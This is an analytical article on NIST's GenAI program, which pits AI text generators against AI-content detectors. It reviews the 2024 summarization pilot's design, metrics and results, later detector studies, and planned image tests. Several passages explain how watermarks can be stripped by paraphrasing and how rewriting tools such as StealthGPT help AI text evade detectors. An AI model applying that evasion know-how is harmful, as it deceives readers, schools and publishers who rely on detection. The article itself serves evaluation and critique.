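# NIST GenAI: the US government's tests of whether AI-generated content can be told from human-made content

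## Why NIST began testing AI-content detectors

NIST GenAI is a US government program that tests whether software can tell AI-generated content from human-made content. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs it as a contest. Some teams enter AI systems meant to produce output that passes as human work, and others enter software meant to detect that output. NIST scores each side against the other. It launched the program in April 2024 with a pilot on short written summaries. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program (GenAI)* (2025) now lists challenges for text, images and computer code.

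NIST, the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department, develops standards and test methods but does not regulate. In its open evaluations, it assembles one set of test items, gives it to every entrant without the answers, and grades all their submissions with the same formulas.

AI-content detectors needed a standard test. NIST's 2024 survey of the field, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4), noted that many studies blame a lack of standard tests and datasets for the difficulty of evaluating text detectors. The published figures it collected varied widely. For image detectors tested on pictures from a generator they had not trained on, one 2023 paper reported accuracy of 61% to 70%, and one from 2022 reported 50% to 62%. For synthetic audio, the figures ranged from 50%, which is no better than chance, to well above 90%. Nobody could use these figures to rank the detectors,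 because the methods and the test data both varied.

Meanwhile, people were already acting on detector output. AI 100-4 mentions students wrongly accused of cheating because of text detectors, and research in which detectors flagged English written by non-native speakers more often than English written by native speakers. A false positive occurs when a detector labels a human-made item as AI-generated.

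### What the executive order asked for

The political push came on October 30, 2023, when President Joe Biden signed the order on AI safety that the Federal Register printed as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Section 4.5 concerns "synthetic content", meaning information that algorithms, AI among them, have significantly modified or generated. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days, until late June 2024, to report on existing standards and tools, and on ones that further research might supply, for six purposes:

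- authenticating content and tracking where it came from
- labeling synthetic content, for instance with watermarks
- detecting synthetic content
- stopping generative AI from making child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of real people
- testing the software that does any of this
- auditing and maintaining synthetic content

Guidance on authentication and detection was due within 180 days of the report. Within another 180 days, the White House budget office was to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate their own content. The council that writes federal purchasing rules was to consider amending them to match. If every step had taken the full time allowed, the budget office's guidance would have been due in June 2025.

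Section 4.5 mentions NIST only once, as the agency through which the Commerce Secretary would advise the budget office on government content. The other duties went to the Secretary, but NIST did part of the work. *Synthetic Content* (2023), NIST's page about the assignment, describes the agency as contributing to the Secretary's report. AI 100-4 grew out of that assignment and covers the same six purposes. NIST released a draft in April 2024. The US AI Safety Institute, a body inside NIST, announced the final version on November 20, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*.

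NIST called GenAI part of its response to Biden's order, without tying it to any one paragraph. The closest basis for it in section 4.5 is the item on testing software. Another is in section 4.1, where Biden told NIST by name to launch an initiative on benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, though with a focus on harmful ones such as cyberattack and biological risk. Biden did not order a contest between AI systems and detectors in section 4.5, and that format looks like the agency's own choice.

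### Generators, detectors and three ways to detect

The contest has two roles. A generator is an AI system, or the team behind it, that produces content meant to pass as human-made. A detector, which NIST calls a "discriminator", is a system that scores each item from 0 (human-made) to 1 (AI-generated).

NIST had separate reasons for testing generators. In *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, the agency's report on the pilot, Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025) wrote that knowing when people cannot distinguish a generator's output from human work helps them judge how far to trust AI with jobs that humans traditionally did. They added that a generator that can defeat skilled detectors matters for national security because an adversary could use it.

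A detector can go about its job in several ways, and in AI 100-4 NIST sorted them into three groups. Systems can combine them.

**Reading provenance data.** Provenance data is information attached to content that records where it came from and how it was made or changed. Some of it travels beside the content as metadata, in the fields of a file, and a cryptographic signature can vouch for who wrote it. Alternatively, the content itself can carry a watermark, a signal placed there at generation so that a matching detector can find it later. (NIST also counts visible marks, such as a logo across a photograph, and marks added afterwards.)

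One way to hide a watermark in text is to influence which words a language model chooses. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a formula that produces seemingly random numbers sorts the possible next tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model favors the green ones. Readers don't notice, but a detector that can rebuild the lists finds more green tokens than chance would produce.

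Provenance data gives a strong signal, but only if someone adds it and it survives. Many internet platforms strip metadata from uploaded files to protect privacy, and paraphrasing can remove a text watermark. Text is also hard to label in the first place. NIST listed whether metadata can practically be tied to raw text as an open research question. A watermark needs text that could be worded in more than one way, so there is no good place to hide one in the answer to "1 + 1 =".

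**Automated analysis of the content** looks for traces that AI generation leaves, such as odd regularities among the pixels of an image. For text, one common cue is perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is to a language model. Another is whether particular words and phrases cluster. This method is attractive because it needs no cooperation from whoever made the content, and people who want to deceive are unlikely to label their work.

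Detectors rely on traces that keep changing. They tend to do best on the generators they were trained on, and each new detection method gives the makers of generators something to work around. Several studies that NIST cites also found that detectors did little better than chance on short texts. With samples of about 750 words, the AUC (the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one) rose to about 90%. The pilot's summaries were limited to 250 words, which made the detectors' task fairly difficult.

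There is also an argument that text detection must eventually fail. A detector relies on statistical differences between machine and human text. If a generator, or a paraphrasing tool applied to its output, matches the distribution of human writing closely enough, little difference remains. The mathematics is sound, but it does not establish how close actual systems come, and longer texts give a detector more evidence. NIST treated the argument's practical relevance as an open question, which tests on current systems could help answer.

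Crowd workers or subject experts can check or supplement the results of detection software. This is slow and expensive, and it assumes that people can recognize AI content, for which the evidence is weak. In a 2023 study, experienced chatbot users classified answers correctly between 61% and 100% of the time, depending on the language and subject. Another 2023 study found that people did no better than chance at judging text, and a 2024 study found that they performed close to chance on audio, images and video.

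The 2024 pilot tested automated analysis of content. NIST (2024) told entrants in its FAQ that provenance, including watermarks, was out of scope for the time being. In its July slides for a webinar with registrants, NIST (2024) promised to include human detectors alongside AI ones and compare the two. The results it published are scores for AI-based detectors.

In *2024 NIST Generative AI (GenAI)*, the specification for generator teams, Lee, Awad and colleagues (2024) also simplified the question by assuming that AI had written either all of a text or none of it. This makes scoring simple because every item has one right answer, but it leaves out a very common use of these tools, in which a person drafts a paragraph and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar. AI 100-4 lists partly synthetic content as a complication for every detection method.

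### The launch of April 29, 2024

NIST announced the program on April 29, 2024, along with four draft documents that also responded to Biden's order. One was AI 100-4. The others covered the risks of generative AI, secure software development for AI, and a plan for international work on AI standards. NIST asked for comments on all four by June 2. It also wrote that GenAI would help inform the work of the AI Safety Institute.

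TechCrunch reported that NIST was inviting teams from academia, industry and research labs, but the FAQ allowed people to enter only on behalf of a legally registered organization. Foreign organizations could apply, though some might need clearance from NIST's international office. Leaderboards showed results under anonymous labels, and NIST barred entrants from presenting a good score as a NIST endorsement. By the end, 172 people from 83 organizations in 14 countries had registered, according to *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results* (Lee and Iyer, 2025).

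NIST asked how human content differs from synthetic content and how the findings could help users tell them apart, McKay reports in *NIST Launches GenAI Program to Evaluate and Measure Generative AI Technologies*. NIST put the question more combatively on the program's original overview page, quoted in THE Journal's *NIST Introduces National Generative AI Testing Program*: which AI models can produce content that deceives the best detectors as well as humans?

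That second question is circular, because NIST described the best detectors as those most accurate at catching the best generators, but it needed strong detectors to find out which generators were best. So it had to test both together, and the results for each depend on which systems were entered in the other group. For example, any generator would look strong if all the detectors were weak.

According to the FAQ, the pilot's main purpose was to build and try out the systems for later tests. A secondary aim was to make a preliminary assessment of how well current generators and detectors perform. THE Journal wrote that the findings would guide NIST's recommendations to AI companies on conveying the provenance of their content, but the pilot did not test ways of doing this.

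TechCrunch reported that registration would begin on May 1, the first of two rounds would close on August 2, and final results would follow in February 2025.

### After the revocation

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda that *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked. The revocations did not automatically cancel what agencies had done under them. Trump told two White House policy directors to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate".

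A second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, dealt only with AI. In it, Trump told officials to look for actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance". Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, again as appropriate and as the law allowed. Neither of Trump's orders mentions NIST or its GenAI program.

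The program continued after the revocation, and the pilot's last submissions arrived a week later, on January 27. Lee and Iyer presented results at a workshop on March 26, and NIST published the full report in June, about four months later than planned. The revocation probably doesn't explain that delay, because the pilot was still taking entries in late January and was unlikely to produce final results in February. A NIST schedule shows registration for a new text challenge opening in March 2026. It is unclear why the program survived, but it may have helped that testing AI systems fits a policy of technological leadership about as easily as it fit Biden's policy of safety.

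NIST did change some of its language. In its July 2024 webinar slides, NIST listed "factual, confabulation, or disinformation" as possible subjects for later stages of the program. On the corresponding slide in March 2025, Lee and Iyer kept only "factual". In the June report, Iyer and colleagues added that NIST takes no position in its evaluations on whether AI-generated content is factual. The timing suggests that NIST was being cautious under a new administration, but it could also have narrowed its plans as a routine step after a pilot.

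## How the 2024 text pilot worked

### The summarizing task

Each generator team received a list of topics, each with a short statement of what a reader wanted to know and about 25 news articles on the subject. The team's system had to answer fully automatically, in a plain-text summary of at most 250 words. NIST's checking software rejected longer summaries, and shorter ones earned no bonus. NIST told teams to picture the reader as an intelligence-style "supervisory information analyst" with decisions to make, according to Iyer and colleagues.

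Detector teams received only the summaries, with AI and human ones mixed together, and their systems gave each a detection score. Without the source articles, the detectors could not check summaries for unsupported claims, so they had to rely mostly on the writing.

NIST screened the generators' output for toxic language and measured how closely each summary followed its articles, but it did not judge whether the summary was true. In the first round, each leaderboard measure of closeness was an average of 250 comparisons, with ten summaries each compared to 25 articles. Iyer and colleagues based their analysis on detection scores alone, so a fluent summary with invented facts could do as well as an accurate one.

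### Alternating rounds

NIST alternated between generator and detector rounds so that each side could respond to the other. It made the AI summaries for the first detector round itself, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as baselines. Generator teams summarized the same ten topics in their own first round, and NIST used their summaries in the second detector round. NIST then gave the teams all 45 topics and used the resulting summaries in the third and last detector round.

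| Detector round | Topics | Human summaries | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Generator teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 24 | 40 | 0 | 104 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 270 | 530 |
| 3 | 45 | 180 | 108 | 180 | 1,215 | 1,683 |

Four people summarized each topic, and each NIST baseline produced four summaries per topic. A submission from a generator team contained only one summary per topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo summaries are missing for 18 of the 45 topics because the articles were too long for the model to process.

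A breakdown by Lee and Iyer shows that each test set contained the one before it. Detector teams in the third round were therefore scoring 530 of the summaries for at least the second time. NIST kept the answers secret but returned results for every submission, so a team could change its detector, resubmit and see whether the result improved. Repeating this often enough fits a detector to the test set, so higher scores in later rounds don't necessarily mean better detection in general.

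NIST also chose two existing AI-text detectors as baselines. RADAR-Vicuna-7B is a language model adapted for detection, and RoBERTa-base-openai-detector is a classifier built for it. The baselines' scores appeared on the generator leaderboard, which gave generator teams some feedback before the competing detectors had processed their text.

### Where the human summaries came from

Iyer and colleagues say the articles came from the website of the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of automatic summarization contests that NIST began in 2001. They do not say when people wrote the human summaries.

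The pilot's task is nearly a copy of the one NIST set for the 2007 contest, and the instructions are worded almost the same way. NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* describes 45 topics with 25 articles each, a 250-word limit and no bonus for brevity. Four NIST assessors summarized each topic so that the machines' summaries could be compared with human ones. That made 180 human summaries, the same number as in the pilot's last test set.

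The example in NIST's July 2024 webinar slides fits as well. It summarizes disputes between "AI" and several governments from 1996 to 1998, and the articles for the 2007 contest date from 1996 to 2000. ("AI" here evidently means Amnesty International.)

So NIST probably reused old summaries instead of commissioning new ones. The exact year is a little less certain, because NIST had set the same main task in 2006. The 2005 contest is a worse match, because its topics had 25 to 50 articles each, from the *Financial Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, according to NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*.

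If the summaries do date from about 2007, their "human-written" labels are very reliable, because the writers couldn't have used ChatGPT. A researcher who pays people to write summaries today can't be sure they didn't use it.

The human summaries were also old enough that other people may have had them for 17 years. Dang (2007) reported in *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007* that 32 teams took part in the 2007 contest. NIST has kept the contest's data available since. Its *DUC 2007 Past Data* page lists test data and evaluation results, some of which researchers can get by signing a user agreement. A detector team with the old summaries could have identified the human texts by simple matching, and a language model could have been trained on them. There is no evidence that either happened, but the design did not rule it out.

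The small number of writers may matter more. Dang reports that there were ten assessors, all following the same instructions. A detector could do well by learning those ten people's habits, or the conventions of DUC summaries, but this would not help it much with a student's essay.

### AUC and the Brier scores

The pilot's main measure for detectors was AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of AI texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, for every possible cutoff. Comparing each AI text with each human text gives the same number:

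AUC = (pairs in which the AI text scores higher + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a detector gives two AI texts scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two human texts scores of 0.7 and 0.1. Matching each AI text with each human text makes four pairs. The AI text scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, which is three out of four, so the AUC is 0.75.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a detector gives two AI texts 0.2 and 0.3 and two human texts 0.1 and 0.05, its AUC is a perfect 1, because both AI texts score higher than both human ones. But a user who treats 0.5 as the cutoff will conclude that people wrote all four.

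NIST used Brier scores to catch this kind of error. They measure how far each detection score, *p*, lies from the right answer, which is 1 for an AI text and 0 for a human one:

BrierT = the average of (1 − *p*)² over the AI texts

BrierN = the average of *p*² over the human texts

The T stands for "target" and the N for "nontarget". Lower is better for both. The two detectors above come out as follows:

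| AI texts | Human texts | AUC | BrierT | BrierN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.085 | 0.25 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.05 | 1 | 0.565 | 0.006 |

A detector that gave every text a score of 0.5 would get 0.25 on both Brier scores, so a result above 0.25 is worse than not distinguishing the texts at all. Iyer and colleagues treat a BrierN above 0.25 as a sign of poor calibration. They call a detector well calibrated if it gives AI texts scores near 1 and human texts scores near 0.

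Keeping the two Brier scores separate was sensible because the last test set had about eight AI summaries for every human one. A detector that called everything AI-generated would have had an average squared error of only 0.11 on that set, even though it would have been wrong about every human text and had a BrierN of 1. For a single figure, Iyer and colleagues suggest either weighting the two scores equally or taking the worse one.

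Detector teams may not have prepared for the Brier score at first. The July 2024 slides list it as "coming soon", although first-round detector submissions were already on the leaderboard. A team that expected NIST to grade only how it ranked the texts had little reason to care if its scores were near 0 or near 1.

The leaderboard carried several other measures, including the share of AI texts that a detector catches when it wrongly flags 10% of human texts. On the last test set, 10% means 18 of the 180 human summaries. That error rate is far too high for a school that wants to accuse students of cheating.

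### Two ways for a generator to succeed

Iyer and colleagues described two possible aims for a generator. One is to produce text indistinguishable from human writing, so that a detector scores both kinds alike and its AUC is about 0.5. The other is to mislead the detector into giving AI texts lower scores than human ones. This lowers the AUC below 0.5, and BrierT rises toward 1 if the detector is confident in its mistake.

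These aims conflict. Text that produces an AUC of 0.2 can be distinguished from human writing. The detector's scores reflect a real difference but rank the two kinds of text in the wrong order, so reversing every score would raise the AUC to 0.8. A misleading generator can fool a detector that nobody corrects, but its text still differs from human writing in a way that a better-informed detector could use.

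An AUC of 0.5 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the AI texts score 0.1 and 0.9 and the human texts score 0.4 and 0.6, the AUC is 0.5 even though the two sets of scores clearly differ. A broken detector that gives every text the same score also gets 0.5, whatever the generator wrote. An AUC near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence about a generator's writing unless several competent detectors produce it. As Lee and Iyer pointed out, the AUC also depends on which human texts NIST put in the test set, which generator teams could not control.

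### Who took part

Most of the 83 registered organizations never competed. Only six generator teams and 11 detector teams sent anything in. (Lee and Iyer placed the registrants in 14 countries, the later report by Iyer and colleagues in 13.)

Teams could enter on either side or both, according to the plan for detector teams by Lee and colleagues. Four entered on both, so there were 13 different teams, which NIST identified only by codes such as "804fe". Eight came from industry, four from universities and one from government. Iyer and colleagues counted 14 participating organizations but did not explain the figure. They may have included NIST, which entered a baseline detector in the third round.

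Paperwork may have discouraged some generator teams. Generator teams had to sign a second agreement allowing NIST to pass their output to the detector teams, and NIST refused to change the terms. In the July slides, NIST estimated that approval would take one or two days for a detector team and one or two weeks for a generator team.

More teams dropped out as the pilot went on:

| Round | Teams | Submissions |
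|---|---|---|
| Generators, round 1 | 6 | 27 |
| Generators, round 2 | 3 | 21 |
| Detectors, round 1 | 11 | 50 |
| Detectors, round 2 | 8 | 137 |
| Detectors, round 3 | 6 | 160, plus 1 from NIST |

(An appendix to the NIST report credits the second generator round with seven teams and 47 submissions. It seems to have added the two rounds together, and it lists only six teams. The figure of 21 fits the 945 summaries that the round added, at 45 per submission.)

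The number of detector submissions more than tripled while the number of teams nearly halved, because a few teams submitted repeatedly. Three teams sent 150 of the 160 team submissions in the last round, including 92 from one company. Any average over submissions therefore mostly reflects those three teams' results.

According to the appendix, one company, team 87a8c, made 12 generator submissions in the first round and 17 in the second. Together these contained 885 summaries, or about 59% of the AI text in the last test set. The company also competed as a detector, as did the other two generator teams that stayed for the second round. When Iyer and colleagues compared generators with detectors, they excluded pairings of a team's detector with its own generator.

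They do not name the AI models the generator teams used. Lee and Iyer told the March 2025 workshop that having more developers of the most advanced models take part would help, so the pilot probably provides less evidence about the best generators of its time than its opening question suggested.

Teams ran their systems on their own computers and uploaded the results. NIST could check that a file was complete and that its scores were between 0 and 1, but it could not check that software had produced a summary or a score without human help. For its next text contest, NIST planned to collect the packaged software itself, according to its *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan*.

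## What the three detection rounds found

The pilot's results ranged from nearly perfect detection to worse than guessing, sometimes for the same team. Detectors beat generators more often with each round, and NIST took this as a sign that detectors had improved. This is weak evidence, because the teams and test texts also changed between rounds.

### Round 1: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In the first round, NIST generated all the AI summaries itself, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The best submission, from a university team, 6655b, reached an AUC of 0.996 against GPT-3.5 and 1.000 against GPT-4, with low Brier scores, according to Iyer and colleagues.

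Another submission from the same team had an AUC of 0.48 against GPT-3.5 and a BrierT of 1, the worst possible value. It scored both human and AI summaries at or very near zero, so a user would have concluded that people wrote all of them.

Most submissions performed much worse than the best one. Iyer and colleagues selected those with an AUC of at least 0.9 and both Brier scores no higher than 0.25. Only 12 of the 50 submissions met these criteria for GPT-3.5, and 16 did for GPT-4.

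They also compared the 50 AUCs for GPT-3.5 with the 50 for GPT-4 to test whether one model was harder to detect, and found no significant difference (p = 0.11). For BrierT, the p-value was 0.07, closer to the usual cutoff of 0.05 but still above it.

This test was not very sensitive because it treated the two sets of results as separate samples, although the same 50 submissions produced both. Comparing each submission's two results would have removed much of the noise. The 12 submissions that appear on both lists all did better against GPT-4 than against GPT-3.5, on both AUC and BrierT. This is limited evidence, since nine of the 12 came from one team and the GPT-3.5 summaries covered only six of the ten topics, but it doesn't support the idea that the more advanced model was harder to detect.

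### NIST's win rates

At the March 2025 workshop, Lee and Iyer turned the results into wins and losses. A detector submission beat a generator submission if its AUC was above 0.5 and its BrierT was below 0.25. Detectors won 52% of these pairings in the first round, 56% in the second and 76% in the third.

| Round | Detector win rate | Generator submissions, counting each NIST model as one | Detector submissions from company 18126 | Human summaries repeated from earlier rounds |
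|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 2 | 8 of 50 (16%) | 0 of 40 |
| 2 | 56% | 29 | 47 of 137 (34%) | 40 of 100 |
| 3 | 76% | 50 | 92 of 161 (57%) | 100 of 180 |

This is a low bar, because an AUC of 0.51 is barely better than guessing and the rule ignores BrierN. Suppose a detector gives every AI text a score of 0.9 and every human text 0.8. Its AUC is 1 and its BrierT is 0.01, so it wins every pairing. But anyone using 0.5 as the cutoff would label every human text as AI-generated.

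### Two submissions from the last round

For the third round, Iyer and colleagues published a list of near-perfect results and a list of near-total failures. To make the first list, a detector needed an AUC of at least 0.995 against a particular generator submission and Brier scores below 0.0125. The second list has pairings with an AUC of 0.5 or less and a BrierT of at least 0.99. (The two columns of submission numbers in the list of successes appear to be swapped. It has 397 and 409 as generator submissions, but the report's appendix assigns both numbers to detector teams.)

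Submission 409 was company b3cd9's only submission in that round. It was nearly perfect against 26 of the 50 generator submissions, including GPT-4 and work by five of the six generator teams. Its results against the other 24 were neither nearly perfect nor poor enough to appear on the list of failures, which leaves a wide range of possible results.

Submission 397, from company 18126, appears on both lists. It was nearly perfect against seven generator submissions, all from company 87a8c. Against four others, two of them also from 87a8c, it had an AUC of 0.4972 and a BrierT of 1.0000, which means it scored essentially all of their summaries as human.

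Its published figures make it possible to work out what probably happened. Suppose it gave one of the 180 human summaries a score of 1 and the other 179 a score of 0:

- BrierN is 1 ÷ 180 = 0.0056.
- If a generator's summaries all score 1, each one beats 179 human summaries and ties with one. The AUC is 179.5 ÷ 180 = 0.9972.
- If a generator's summaries all score 0, each one ties with 179 human summaries and loses to one. The AUC is 89.5 ÷ 180 = 0.4972.

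All three numbers match the published ones to four decimal places. The report does not include the individual scores, but this match suggests that nearly all of 397's scores were zeros or ones, and that it labeled one human summary AI-generated with complete certainty.

The seven submissions that 397 caught contained 315 summaries and the four it missed contained 40, so an average over all the summaries would mostly hide the failure. Those 40 summaries were also in the second test set, so Company 18126 had already processed them.

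One detector could easily identify AI text that another missed. Submission 409 detected GPT-4's summaries almost perfectly, while submission 412, also from company 18126, had an AUC of 0.46 and a BrierT of 0.997 on them.

AI-generated text can mislead a detector without resembling human writing. Another detector submission from company 18126 had an AUC of 0.0083 on ten summaries from university team 804fe. Reversing its scores would have raised the AUC to about 0.99, so those summaries were easy to tell from human writing.

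The 27 pairings in the list of failures are not all independent. Eight of them involve four submissions from team 6655b that got exactly the same AUC and BrierT against the same two generator submissions. These four were probably near-copies of one detector.

### Did the detectors improve?

Lee and Iyer concluded that detectors did well against all but a few generator submissions and that their win rate had improved. In the June report, Iyer and colleagues pooled the AUCs from each round and found a larger share close to 1 each time. They took this as a sign that detectors had generally improved, though they acknowledged that the test sets differed.

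The same pattern could have other causes. The most important is probably that company 18126 sent a growing share of the detector submissions, from 16% in the first round to 57% in the last. If its detectors had won 90% of their pairings in every round and everyone else's had won 45%, the overall win rate would have risen from 52% to 60% to 71% without any detector improving. These rates are hypothetical, and at least two of the company's eight first-round submissions did badly. But ruling this explanation out would require win rates by team, which neither the slides nor the report gives as numbers.

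The generators being tested against also changed. In the last round, 17 of the 50 generator submissions were new work by company 87a8c, and submission 409 was nearly perfect against 12 of them. If the company's new summaries were easy to recognize, that would have raised the win rate. But they weren't easy for every detector, since four of the 17 completely fooled one from team 6655b.

Repeated texts, especially the human ones, may also have helped the detectors. Of the 180 human summaries in the last round, 100 had appeared before. Every AUC in the round depends on those 180 summaries, so a detector tuned to the repeated ones would look better against every generator.

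The departure of the five detector teams could have raised or lowered the average. One team had a submission with an AUC of 0.48 against GPT-4, but two others had submissions above 0.98.

Some of the data was also poor. Lee and Iyer said that a few detector submissions did not look "real", including one that gave every text a score of 1, and that NIST would have to remove them before drawing inferences. In the last round, 27 of the 50 generator submissions had only ten summaries each, so a single summary could decide a pairing. A detector that confidently misses two of the ten has a BrierT of 0.2 and can still win, but a third miss raises its BrierT to 0.3 and it loses.

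The best sign of real progress comes from company b3cd9, which submitted only once per round and so could not improve by trial and error within a round. Between the first and last rounds, its AUC against GPT-4 rose from 0.938 to 0.997, and its BrierN fell from 0.074 to 0.006. However, this is only one team, and the comparison is imperfect because the last round covered 45 topics instead of ten.

Six teams took part in all three rounds. Comparing each team's results across rounds on the texts that stayed the same would be a much better test, though it would still have to account for tuning. Iyer and colleagues left the more detailed analysis to a later publication. In October 2026, NIST's program page listed the June report and the workshop slides, but no follow-up.

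The report's abstract also states that AI summaries "increasingly resemble human writing", but the results don't show this. Iyer and colleagues did not measure whether generators improved between rounds, and the rising win rate, if anything, suggests the opposite.

NIST was fairly open about the pilot's limits. Lee and Iyer described their results as descriptive statistics and warned that anyone drawing serious inferences from them would need to account for uncertainty. They also said the results would apply to real uses only to the extent that the test sets resembled those uses. Iyer and colleagues noted that the pilot covered only summaries and that some detectors may have relied on language patterns particular to the human-written summaries.

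### What a false positive rate means in use

The texts that a school or publisher receives may be mostly human-written, unlike the pilot's last test set. If so, a larger share of the texts a detector flags there would be false alarms, even if its error rates stayed the same.

If 50 of 1,000 texts (5%) are AI-generated, a detector that catches 90% of AI texts finds 45 of them. If it also flags 10% of human texts, the rate on NIST's leaderboard, it wrongly flags 95 of the 950 human ones. Of its 140 flags, 45 are right, or about one in three. If it flagged only 1% of human texts, it would make nine or ten wrong flags, and more than 80% of its flags would be right.

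Submission 397 appears to have wrongly flagged only one of 180 human texts. That rate would be better still, producing about five wrong flags. But 180 human texts are too few to establish such a low rate. One error in 180 is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 3%, and a 3% rate would produce 29 wrong flags. Even this range assumes that future writers resemble the pilot's small group.

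### Tests with newer models and more human text

Later studies have used far more human writing, and the best commercial detectors did very well in them. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write matching passages.

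Epoch AI, a research organization, tested June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on 495 pre-ChatGPT passages by well-known writers and on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each AI model wrote some passages from a short, plain prompt and others after reading five passages by a particular author, with instructions to imitate the style.

| Detector | 2025 test: human texts flagged | 2025 test: AI texts missed, by model | 2026 test: human texts flagged | 2026 test: plain AI texts missed | 2026 test: imitations missed |
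|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

(The 2025 figures use a cutoff of 0.5. The 2026 figures use each detector's own verdict and count "mixed" as a miss.)

Jabarian and Imas also tested an open-source detector based on the RoBERTa language model. It wrongly flagged 95% of the human passages at a cutoff of 0.5, and its AUC was often near or below 0.5. NIST probably used the same detector as one of its two baselines. If so, generator teams may have learned little from its scores on the generator leaderboard about how they would do against a good detector.

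General-purpose AI models can now tell AI-generated text from human writing too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. On 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini flagged one and Pangram flagged none. One author works for Pangram's maker, but the datasets are public. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly judged who had written the prose only 55% of the time.

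So detectors can reliably identify plain AI text in English, at least when it is a few hundred words long. The pilot's mixed results reflect the particular detectors that teams entered more than what detectors can do today.

Disguised text is harder to detect. In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors missed between 24% and 29% of imitations of scientific writing. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to evade detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. In one contest at PAN, a series of text-analysis contests, some participants have supplied disguised text to break other participants' detectors, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026).

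Detectors, especially those that researchers train themselves, are also less accurate on unfamiliar material. *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the computational linguistics conference COLING. The baseline detector was 96.2% accurate on texts from the same sources as its training data, but 74.9% accurate on the final test, which used other sources. The best of 36 teams reached about 83%. That team's detector correctly classified 97% of peer reviews, a kind of text it had trained on, but only 48% of a set that included blogs, emails, game reviews and AI text altered to look human.

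The last-placed team scored 82% on the same set. About 83% of the texts in it were AI-generated, so a detector could score that well by labeling nearly every text as AI. NIST avoided the same problem by keeping its two Brier scores separate.

Even a crude detector can score well on an easy test. *M-DAIGT* (Lamsiyah, Ezzini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the AI texts for training and testing came from the same models and prompts. A simple statistical model that counted words and word pairs scored about 97% on news articles. The NIST pilot was harder in that teams had to supply their own training data. But it used only one kind of text, so its high scores are also poor evidence of how well a detector would work on unfamiliar writing.

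The pilot left out text that people and AI had written together, and later work suggests that this made the task easier. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the best models recognized AI prose only about 80% of the time when a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written or polished the text. Some of that polishing changed only about 2% of the words, so it is debatable whether "AI" was the right answer. Counting partial AI use also puts more human writers at risk of being wrongly flagged. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero rarely labeled them as AI, but the false positive rate rose about tenfold when the study also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts.

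Results in English may not carry over to other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free, widely downloaded detectors on Kazakh text. One flagged 81.4% of the human passages as AI-generated and had an AUC of 0.29, which means it usually gave human passages a higher AI score than AI-generated ones.

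## The image, believability and watermark tests of 2025 and 2026

NIST published plans for an image test on March 13, 2025, about two weeks before it presented the text pilot's results. It has since announced a more ambitious text challenge and a challenge on image watermarks. In autumn 2026 its program page listed no results for any of the three.

### The image pilot

The generator teams' task was much like the one in the text pilot. Under NIST's (2025) plan for them, each system would receive a description of up to three sentences and produce up to ten realistic images matching it. One sample prompt asked for a young man with glasses looking up at the sky. The system had to make one image from NIST's exact wording. For the others, its software could rewrite the prompt and add one or two sample images, but it had to use the same prompt for all of them. The image from NIST's wording served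 as a baseline, so if detectors caught it but missed the other nine, the rewritten prompt would be the likely reason.

Detectors had to separate these images from photographs and from frames of videos or films. NIST (2025) kept AUC and the two Brier scores in its plan for detector teams. It also told each team to state its cutoff for calling an image AI-generated.

NIST planned to remove EXIF metadata, the camera and software details that an image file can carry, before giving the generated images to detectors. It also required generators to use one file format and a fixed list of image sizes. These rules left detectors little to use except the picture itself. Watermarks could still have survived, because the required format preserves every pixel and NIST did not mention removing hidden marks. A detector that could read a generator's watermark would have had an advantage.

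The pilot covered only images generated entirely by AI. NIST left manipulated images, including deepfakes made that way, for possible later tests. It also did not plan to crop, blur or compress the test images, although people and websites often do this to pictures.

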